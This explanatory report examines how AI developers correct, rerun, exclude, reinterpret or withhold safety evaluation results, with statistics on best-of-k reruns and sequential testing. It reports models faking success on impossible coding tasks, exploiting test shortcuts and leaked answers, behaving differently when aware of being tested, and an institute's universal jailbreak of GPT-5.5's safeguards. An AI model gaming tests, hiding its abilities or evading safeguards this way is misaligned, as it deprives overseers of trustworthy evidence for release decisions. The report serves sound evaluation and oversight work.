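# Altering or discarding AI safety evaluation results, and what constrains it

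## How safety evaluations feed release decisions, and the ways a result can change

AI developers use safety evaluations to test their models before release. An evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice obtain a virus, or whether it does something it should not, such as cheat on a task. Developers run much of this testing themselves (Business Standard, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, 2026).

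Many of them also publish a safety framework, a set of rules that link evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed. A threshold is the score or finding at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, a restriction or a halt. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the evaluations and the reasons for the release.

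An unfavourable result is one that, taken at face value, would delay a release, restrict it or make it more expensive. The developer may accept the result, correct it, rerun the test, discount part of the result or change the rule that attaches consequences to it. Any of these can be right, since tests break and rules go out of date, but it is hard to tell whether a developer is fixing a real problem or avoiding an inconvenient result. A revision is non-arbitrary when the developer makes it for stated reasons that would have applied equally to a favourable result.

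### Capability tests and behaviour tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. A high score is the unfavourable result, because a model that solves difficult virology problems may need safeguards that a weaker model does not. A behaviour test measures what a model does in a given situation, and the unfavourable result is a high rate of failure. One behaviour test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests by an outside company, measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the two kinds of test in separate chapters, one on alignment (whether the model obeys restrictions and deals honestly with users) and one on the capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks.

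On a set of harmful requests, a refusal counts as a pass, but on a capability test it is closer to missing data. A model that declines a virology problem scores the same zero as one that cannot solve it, and the low score makes the release look safer than it is. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals. Even on tests of behaviour, refusals are a rough measure. Anthropic pointed out in a research post of November 2026, summarised in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), that a model could refuse every question about self-harm, score well, and fail a person in crisis.

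A developer can also have conflicting interests in a single test score, wanting it high to attract customers but below the threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic, for example, uses tests of agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, to show customers what a model can do. The same kind of test informs its assessment of whether a model could carry out AI research on its own.

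### One evaluation, from the choice of test to the system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The *System Card* for the two models (2025) describes Opus 4's biological-weapons testing in some detail, and this testing shows the usual sequence.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and autonomy. It tied the results to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was released under ASL-2, and ASL-3 added stronger security and stronger protection against misuse. For biology, Anthropic's staff and outside partners assembled a set of tests that included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, expert probing and a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a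 weapon. According to Ryan's summary, Anthropic warned that results can change depending on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answer options.

Anthropic then had to choose which versions of the model to test. A model changes throughout its training, and developers save versions, called snapshots, along the way. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4 with safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final release candidate. It used the helpful-only versions because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Different snapshots were strong in different areas, so Anthropic included the scores of all of them in its capabilities report, an approach it described as conservative. A developer that reported only the last snapshot could miss an ability that an earlier one had shown.

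A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI's playbook cites tests on simulated computer networks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the testers raised the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the top of that range, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a failure of measurement. On a dangerous-capability test, that failure favours the developer, because weak elicitation produces a low score without anyone altering a figure.

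Scoring turns the transcripts into a number. For its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic ran tens of thousands of prompts per model and had an automatic grader judge the answers. Developers have some choice in how answers are graded, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the scoring method alone could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it. The same study describes preregistration, which means recording the test, the scoring, the exclusions and the decision rule before anyone sees the results, as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Without preregistration, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer settled on a method before or after seeing the result.

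The developer then compares the scores with the threshold. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team wrote up the findings on Opus 4, a second internal group criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the decision. They could conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, that it lacked the dangerous capability and so did not require the safeguards tied to it (a "rule-out"), or that the evidence supported neither finding. They ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold but could not clearly rule it out, and released it under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

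That middle zone is wide. Nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of its policy. A framework that applies the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases will lead to very different releases from one that waits for proof of danger, even if every score is identical.

Publication is the last step, and the published result may not be the one behind the decision. The Claude 4 card generally presents results from the final, deployed model, although Anthropic drew on every snapshot to decide the safety level. For many of the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) instead gives the result of the highest-scoring snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by the threshold they inform, which makes it easier to see which results influenced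 the decision.

### Eight ways a result can change

After the first number arrives, a developer can do eight different things that change what the number is or what follows from it.

| Act | What the developer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Amends a wrong figure, calculation or description | The evidence |
| Rerunning | Runs the same test again on the same model | The evidence, which grows |
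| Excluding | Takes some test items or transcripts out of the count | The evidence, which shrinks |
| Reinterpreting | Keeps the score and draws a different conclusion from it | The conclusion; the score stands |
| Replacing the test | Relies on another test, or on expert judgement, instead | The evidence |
| Moving the threshold | Changes the score that triggers a rule, or what the rule then requires | Only the consequence |
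| Fixing and retesting | Alters the model or its safeguards and tests the new version | The thing under test; the old result stays true of the old version |
| Withholding | Keeps the result from the public or from others who would use it | Who knows; the result itself stands |

Correction is the most legitimate way to change a result, because it requires a specific, demonstrated error in the testing that explains the result and justifies setting it aside. Quality engineers call such an error an assignable cause. A developer can rerun an evaluation without finding an error, and this may be sensible because model outputs vary from run to run. But a developer that reruns evaluations only when the results are bad, and keeps the best result, will eventually get a good one.

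Excluding some test runs can change a result substantially. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The exclusion was reasonable, because METR did not set out to measure cheating. But it also roughly halved a capability score, and a developer would prefer the lower score, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators show which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on that judgement. Omitting data can do as much harm as altering it, and United States rules on research misconduct count omission as falsification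 when it makes the research record inaccurate.

A developer can reinterpret a result without changing the score. Anthropic had planned to rule out the autonomy capability straightforwardly if a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those thresholds, and Anthropic kept the scores in the system card but ruled the capability out anyway, partly because of a staff survey. Whether this was reinterpretation or replacing a test with judgement depends partly on how it is described. It was reinterpretation if the benchmark still counted for something, but replacement if the survey would have decided the question whatever the benchmark showed.

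Replacing a test causes less trouble when the old and new results can be compared. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and evaluated models again with the new setup. Readers could then tell whether a result had changed because of the model or the test.

A developer can change the effect of an evaluation result without altering any data by moving a threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework left past scores unchanged, but it dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, which changed what the company would have to do in response to a future score.

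The purpose of safety testing is to get problems in the model fixed. Testing a fixed model differs from a rerun because the second result describes a different system. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant had rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the updated variant refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It published both results and added that variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A perfect score on the test that exposed a fault does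 not show how the fixed model handles requests that the test leaves out.

In a similar case, Anthropic's Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, slightly below its predecessor's 98.96%. When staff reran the biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, the safeguards blocked every harmful response, and the overall figure rose to 98.76%. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can see how much of the performance comes from the model and how much from the safeguards.

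Withholding a result is the hardest act to detect from outside, because a missing result can also mean that nobody ran a test. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had such a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The count does not show whether the companies withheld bad results for those models, did not bother to publish good ones, or never tested them. Gray Swan, by contrast, undertakes to publish every result from its own tests.

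### Corrections in the published record

Most changes to published evaluations are routine, as they should be. Anthropic puts a changelog near the front of its system cards, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also has one. Two of Anthropic's entries show how ordinary correction works and where it can fall short.

The first correction concerns a behaviour test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic's staff wrote coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, for instance because a check contained a bug or a necessary component was missing. They then counted how often a model faked success, typically by writing code that recognised the check and returned the expected answer. They ran the tasks with and without an added instruction to write a general solution and to say so if a task was infeasible or a check was wrong. The original card of May 2025 reported that, with that instruction, Opus 4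 faked success 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 10%. The corrected rates are 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic published the corrected figures on 5 August 2025, in an addendum for a later model, and amended the original card on 2 September with a footnote giving the old and new figures side by side. The revision made one model look nearly four times worse and the other somewhat better, which is more consistent with fixing a mistake than with improving the company's image. The footnote attributes small changes in the rates without the instruction to additional testing with a larger sample, and the changes in the rates with the instruction to an error that it does not describe.

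The correction changed the table's numbers but not its caption, which still says the instruction cut the faking rate more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. On the corrected figures, with both models at 51% without the instruction, the reductions are about 2.7-fold and 7.3-fold. The caption also still ranks Opus 4 best on this measure and suggests on that basis that it may be the easier of the two to steer, although the corrected figures put Sonnet 4 ahead. Since the test was separate from those that set the safety level, the mistake had no evident bearing on the release.

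The second entry, in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, concerns ARC-AGI-1, a public benchmark of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had stated that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set. On 24 November 2025 it corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test sets. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. ARC-AGI-1 measures general ability, not danger, but training on test questions can spoil any evaluation, because the model may remember answers when it seems to be reasoning. Correcting the description of a test can therefore matter more than correcting a score, because readers need the description to judge which scores to trust.

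The same changelog lists fixes for a doubled "of" and a wrong figure reference, as well as a new section on another benchmark. Nothing marks the training-data entry as more important, so a reader has to go through the whole list to find it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which tried to forecast how a model would behave in public use, gives a fuller example of how to correct results. The researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they improved their method and filed revised predictions on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected an error, and the correction strengthened the baseline they were comparing their method with. They reported the initial, revised and final results together, all scored the same way, so readers can follow each change and see that the April revision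 could not have been a response to the outcomes.

### The pressure on the people who decide

The plainest account of the incentive comes from Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind these frameworks and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released the rewritten policy, he explained the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

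Karnofsky's argument concerned the highest thresholds in Anthropic's old policy. One covered models that could lift a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, and another covered models that could dramatically speed up AI development. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed either threshold, the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little good, since competitors would carry on. As a result, he wrote, there was an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and he felt similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

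Karnofsky's statement that risk assessments took place under pressure is credible, because he was close to the decisions and a company gains little from admitting this. But he was also defending a policy that he had spent about a year pushing for, and the pressure was one of his reasons for it. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, describe the same logic, in which burdensome consequences discourage a company from declaring that it has reached a threshold and so may lead to a misleading picture of the risk. However, they present this as Anthropic's justification, not as their own independent finding. Karnofsky's claim that no unreasonable calls resulted is an insider's judgement of his own organisation. It may well be right, but people under pressure are poorly placed to notice small concessions, and each doubtful rule-out can look reasonable on its own.

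In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Gallagher concludes more broadly from the same remark that companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will predictably give way, even if no one involved is negligent. The record is more mixed. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that two months earlier OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done.

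These cases differed in what the developer stood to lose. Opus 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra both went on sale with extra safeguards. Karnofsky counts Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against misuse as a partial success for the old policy, because the target was ambitious but achievable. He says the distortion arose at the thresholds that would trigger a pause. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes accept that kind of loss, at least for two months and with a successor on the way. A developer's decision to accept a bad result in this way is public almost by nature, but a quietly rerun test, or a rule-out that a stricter reader would have rejected, may leave no public trace.

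## Running an evaluation again after a bad result

A developer that gets a bad result can run the evaluation again in three ways. It can put the same model through the same test on fresh samples, which shows how much of the first result was luck. It can test the same model under changed settings, such as a new question format or more attempts at each task. Or it can change the model or its safeguards and test the new version.

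### The same model on fresh samples

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. The prompts themselves are only a sample of those the developer might have used. Suppose that a model has a probability p of passing a test on any one run, and that the runs are independent. It fails a single run with probability 1 − p and fails all of k runs with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore:

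1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent run has some fixed, nonzero chance of passing, the probability of at least one pass approaches certainty as the number of runs grows, so a developer that keeps rerunning an evaluation and keeps only its best run will eventually get a pass.

Suppose a release rule allows at most 5 failures in 100 prompts, and a model's true failure rate is 8%. The model should not pass, but the number of failures varies between runs, and the binomial distribution gives it about an 18% chance of 5 or fewer in a single run. If the developer takes the best of three runs, the chance of a pass rises to about 45%, and with the best of five it is about 63%. Even though no figure has been altered, reporting only the passing run misleads readers because they do not know about the others.

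A ban on reruns would be unfair to developers of good models, because 100 prompts is a small sample. A model with a true failure rate of 4% still fails a single run about 21% of the time by bad luck. More data would help show whether a failure was bad luck, as long as the earlier results still count. Under a pooled rule, the developer adds up the failures from every run and applies the same 5% limit to the total. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

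| Rule | Model that fails 8% of prompts | Model that fails 4% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One run, at most 5 failures in 100 | 18% | 79% |
| Best of three runs | 45% | 99% |
| Best of five runs | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Three runs pooled, at most 15 failures in 300 | 3% | 85% |
| Five runs pooled, at most 25 failures in 500 | 0.6% | 89% |

Pooling the runs gives a more accurate estimate because the sample is larger, which helps the good model and hurts the bad one. Counting only the best run helps both models, but it helps the bad one more. A developer that believes its bad result was a fluke should therefore be willing to accept pooling. Regulated laboratories that test medicines limit retesting for much the same reason.

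These figures depend on the runs being independent. If the developer reuses the same 100 prompts, any that reliably draw a harmful answer will do so in every run, so reruns change the result less than the formula predicts. Three passes over those prompts also provide less information than 300 different prompts.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a success rate on expert-level cybersecurity tasks of 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% with five. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 66.7% chance of success, the formula would predict 99.6% with five attempts. The margins of error are wide, but the measured rate was probably lower because some tasks were hard for the model on every attempt.

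### Looking at the results more than once

The pooled figures assume that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance. If the developer instead orders a second run only after a bad first one, the model gets an extra chance to pass, even if the developer counts every failure from both runs. In the example, the model that fails 8% of prompts has an 18% chance of passing on the first run. The second run, with a limit of 10 failures in the combined 200 prompts, adds almost 2 percentage points. The total is well below the 33% chance the model would get from the best of two separate runs, but the second run can only raise the error rate, because it never reverses a lucky pass on the first.

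A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that in the extreme case, someone who checks the p-value continuously and stops as soon as it looks significant is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models efficiently, similarly warns that the intervals many evaluators use to express uncertainty may stop being valid when an evaluator keeps monitoring them and uses the data to decide when to stop.

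Sequential tests let evaluators check results repeatedly, but require stronger evidence before they may stop. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. Many newer versions use an "e-process". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical practice, explains an e-process as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence against it.

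For the release example, the hypothesis to bet against is that the model fails at least 8% of prompts. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and backs a failure rate of 4%. After each acceptable answer, the stake is multiplied by 0.96/0.92, or about 1.043. After each failure it halves, since 0.04/0.08 is 0.5. At a true failure rate of exactly 8%, the gains and losses cancel out on average:

0.92 × (0.96/0.92) + 0.08 × 0.5 = 1

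At any higher failure rate, the bettor loses on average. If the model fails at least 8% of prompts, Ville's inequality limits the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%. The limit holds however often the developer checks the results and whenever it decides to stop. A rule that permits release once the stake reaches 20 therefore has an error rate of at most 5%.

This method requires more testing. The stake would take 71 prompts to reach 20 for a model with no failures, and about 230 on average for a model that truly fails 4% of the time. Each failure cancels the gains from about 16 acceptable answers. A run with 5 failures in 100 prompts passes the original release rule but leaves the stake at about 1.8, which is weak evidence that the model's failure rate is below 8%.

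Zhou and colleagues designed their method for audits in which the auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases. They run two tests at once, each framed as a bet against a claim. The first bet is against the claim that the model meets its performance target on every sizeable group of inputs, and winning it shows that the model has a weakness. The second is against the claim that the auditor's search will eventually find such a group, and winning it means the model has passed this audit. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a firm conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Sequential statistics can correct for repeated looks at the results, but a pass shows that the model is robust in general only if the auditor is good enough to find a weakness where one exists.

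*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the evaluator starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as data arrive. It recommends stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad, and argues that Bayesian conclusions stay valid whatever the reason for stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* is more sceptical. According to the work it reviews, the Bayes factor, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, is unaffected by the rule for when to stop only under specific conditions.

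Both approaches in this disagreement give the evaluator some freedom over when to stop, but they require it to include all the data collected up to that point, so a developer cannot discard its bad runs under either one. *Knowing When to Stop* adds that the stopping decision may be unsound if the model changes during the evaluation. A developer that patches its model between the second and third runs therefore has to start a new count.

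### When it is cautious to take the highest score

Selecting one result from many does not always favour the developer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic counted the scores of every snapshot, as it had for Opus 4, and ran the agentic evaluations several times on each. On a capability test, this kind of selection pushes towards stronger safeguards.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because it is often the luckiest. On a capability test, this bias makes it more convincing to rule out an ability. If even the highest score of the strongest snapshot falls short of the threshold, the model probably lacks the ability. The bias may also sometimes lead a developer to apply safeguards that the model does not need. On a behaviour test, choosing the best score would mean choosing the snapshot or run with the fewest failures, and the bias would favour release.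 A cautious developer selects the least welcome result, which is the highest score on a capability test and the worst behaviour on a behaviour test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some developers could select favourable results on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers let these developers test several variants of a model privately and publish the score of only one. The researchers looked for private variants tested between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

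To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers submitted two copies of one model without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was noise, but a developer could still have published the higher score and gained four places. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

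The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they did not show how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena measures what users prefer and is not a safety test, but a developer could select the best behaviour score in the same way. Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test several candidates, since a project often produces a few versions with different strengths. They propose that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. On a safety test, publishing every score would let readers see whether a pass was typical or the best of many.

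### The same model under changed settings

A developer can also rerun a test with different tools, instructions, question formats or numbers of attempts. This may correct a real weakness in the first test, but the two scores then measure slightly different things.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task can greatly change its score. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind gave a model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. The company later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72. The new score was worse for the company because a high score on that test suggests a dangerous ability.

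Stein-Perlman argued that giving a model several attempts better measures its usefulness, because real users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. He noted that Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts and count a single success as a pass. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably get a model that succeeded one time in ten to succeed much more often.

Counting any success in k attempts uses the same formula as taking the best of k safety runs, but it can be the right measure of a dangerous ability because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time, so a developer could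 easily have missed the ability.

The right number of attempts depends on what the test is meant to measure. On its own simulated networks, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 sixteen trials per scenario and counted the scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. On a test of simpler attacks on websites, it measured the success rate of single attempts because it wanted to know how consistently the model could find weaknesses. An attacker who needs many attempts is also easier to detect. Either method is reasonable, but a developer that switches between them after seeing a result should report both figures.

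Better elicitation can have an equally large effect. AI Lab Watch reports that when outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman objected that Meta had relied on the weak results to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities, though he did not think the model had them. In another case, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a test of AI research skills, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's weaker elicitation explained the gap, but the company had not given a reason.

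Behaviour tests are sensitive to settings too. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University gave four benchmarks to six leading models, in versions available in February 2026. These covered social bias, truthfulness, the ability to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds, as developers call the software around a model:

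- ReAct, which lets a model reason and use simple tools over several steps
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers

Gringras registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. Across 60,112 scored responses, the models were safe 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, both within the 2-point margin he had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. With map-reduce it fell to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points.

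Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so the model received the parts as open-ended questions. Gringras suspected that this change of format explained some of the loss, so he ran a smaller comparison of 220 matched questions on five models. The comparison was exploratory, although he fixed its design before collecting the data.

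| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of non-sycophantic answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias (share of correct, unbiased answers) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (a capability test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The open-ended format raised all three safety scores and lowered the capability score. Part of the difference may come from grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Even so, a developer that disliked its model's sycophancy score could have raised it by almost 20 points by switching the format and the grader, without changing the model.

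No single setting raises every model's score. On sycophancy questions, a map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. If a developer changes the scaffold after a bad result, readers therefore cannot correct for the change by a standard amount. The developer has to report that model's results under both settings.

Gringras's results have limits. He built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. When he excluded that model, the average loss from map-reduce shrank to 5.6 points. His scaffolds were simpler than many commercial ones, and his benchmarks did not measure catastrophic risks.

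Gringras also had to change the study partway through, because the questions he had first registered as a sycophancy test turned out to measure factual knowledge about AI. He added a sycophancy benchmark, recorded the change in an addendum, and kept the original questions as a comparison. He also repeated the main analysis under 18 combinations of choices about which models and benchmarks to include and how to treat unreadable answers. The loss from map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18. A developer that is unsure which settings are right can do the same and report the whole range of results.

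### Testing again after a fix

When a developer changes the model, a better result may mean that the fix worked, or it may be luck. Suppose a model has an 18% chance of passing on each run, and its developer tests it once, then again after each of four small changes that have no effect. The probability of at least one pass in the five runs is the same 63% as before. Each version has a different name, so the record may look like steady improvement. The identical copies in *The Leaderboard Illusion* show how easily chance alone can give two "variants" different scores.

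Retesting only the prompts that went wrong adds another bias. If each of those prompts draws a harmful answer 30% of the time, about 70% of the failures will disappear on the next run even if the fix does nothing. Prompts that went well the first time by chance aren't retested, so any harmful answers they would now draw are missed. To avoid this, the developer can run the complete test on both the old and new versions, plus some new prompts that weren't used to design the fix. Anthropic generally repeated all its evaluations on each snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which avoids the problem of partial retests.

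Anthropic's corrections to the Opus 4.6 card include a small example of a partial rerun. With improved cheating detection, Anthropic found that the model had reached some of its answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by unintended routes. In the single-agent version, Anthropic marked the three newly flagged answers as wrong. In the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 flagged problems, and the model solved eight of them again. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. It would have fallen by about 0.9 points if Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong. Rerunning them was sensible, since the model might have solved them the first time without the leaked material, but it gave the model a second attempt at only those problems. Anthropic explained both treatments, and the difference was too small to matter much.

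A retest of safeguards is harder to interpret because attackers adapt. The best evidence comes from skilled testers who attack the updated system from scratch, and they need access to the version the developer will release.

This last step failed with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. When the UK AI Security Institute tested those safeguards, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which bypassed them on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked.

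OpenAI did have other evidence, because it had commissioned separate attacks by outside experts. It reported that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from those attacks, but it did not say in its system card whether these included the institute's jailbreak. Blocking known attacks would also be weaker evidence than the result of a new attempt by the team that had broken the safeguards in six hours.

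Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI could monitor users and ban accounts. This reading seems fair. The lack of a retest isn't evidence that the fix failed, but it means the institute's successful attack was the last independent test result on the safeguards before release.

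SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. They differed slightly from the model that went on sale, so SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released version and report any differences as needed. A rerun after release can still find a problem, but the public is already using the model. The later GPT-6.2 Astra case went better, because SecureBio received the updated variants and repeated its test before release.

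## Declaring a test or part of it invalid

A developer can also argue that the test was faulty, without changing the model or rerunning it. The developer will often be right, because evaluations contain wrong answer keys, questions that have leaked onto the internet and bugs that a model can exploit. But a developer has more reason to look for these faults when the result is unwelcome. The table lists five grounds for setting a result aside.

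| Ground | What would demonstrate it | Effect on a capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken items or graders | A correct answer that the grader rejects, or a wrong answer that it accepts | Too low or too high, depending on the fault |
| Contamination (test answers in the training data) | The model reproduces details of a task that nobody gave it, or does much worse on new questions of the same kind | Too high |
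| Cheating | Transcripts in which the model earns a pass without doing the task | Too high if cheating counts as success, possibly too low if it counts as failure |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves differently when a test is more realistic or when researchers suppress its awareness | Too low, if the model holds back |
| Saturation | Scores near the top of the scale, with few hard tasks left | Capped, so the true ability may be higher |

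A developer benefits from showing that a high score on a test for a dangerous capability overstates what the model can do. Contamination and cheating can both support that claim. Evaluation awareness and saturation usually suggest that the model is more capable than its score indicates, so a developer has less reason to raise them.

### Broken items and graders

A fault in the scoring code is the easiest to prove, because readers can check the code themselves. Anthropic found one in GraphWalks, a benchmark in which a model reads a long description of a network and lists the points that meet some condition. When no points do, the correct answer is an empty list, but the original scorer gave that answer zero. Anthropic printed the old code and its fix in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It also reworded an ambiguous instruction and corrected 24 wrong answer keys, although the keys were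 for shorter problems that didn't count towards its reported scores. The new scoring and wording probably helped the model, which suited Anthropic because it wanted a high score, but readers can judge both changes on their merits.

A decision to leave out a whole section of a test is harder to check. On τ²-bench, which tests how a model deals with simulated customers, Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's results for retail and telecoms but not for the airline section. It explained that the benchmark did not yet account for loopholes in the airline's policy, which Anthropic had reported with the previous model. Anthropic raised this complaint before Opus 4.6 had a score, which supports the explanation, but readers still can't see what the airline score would have been.

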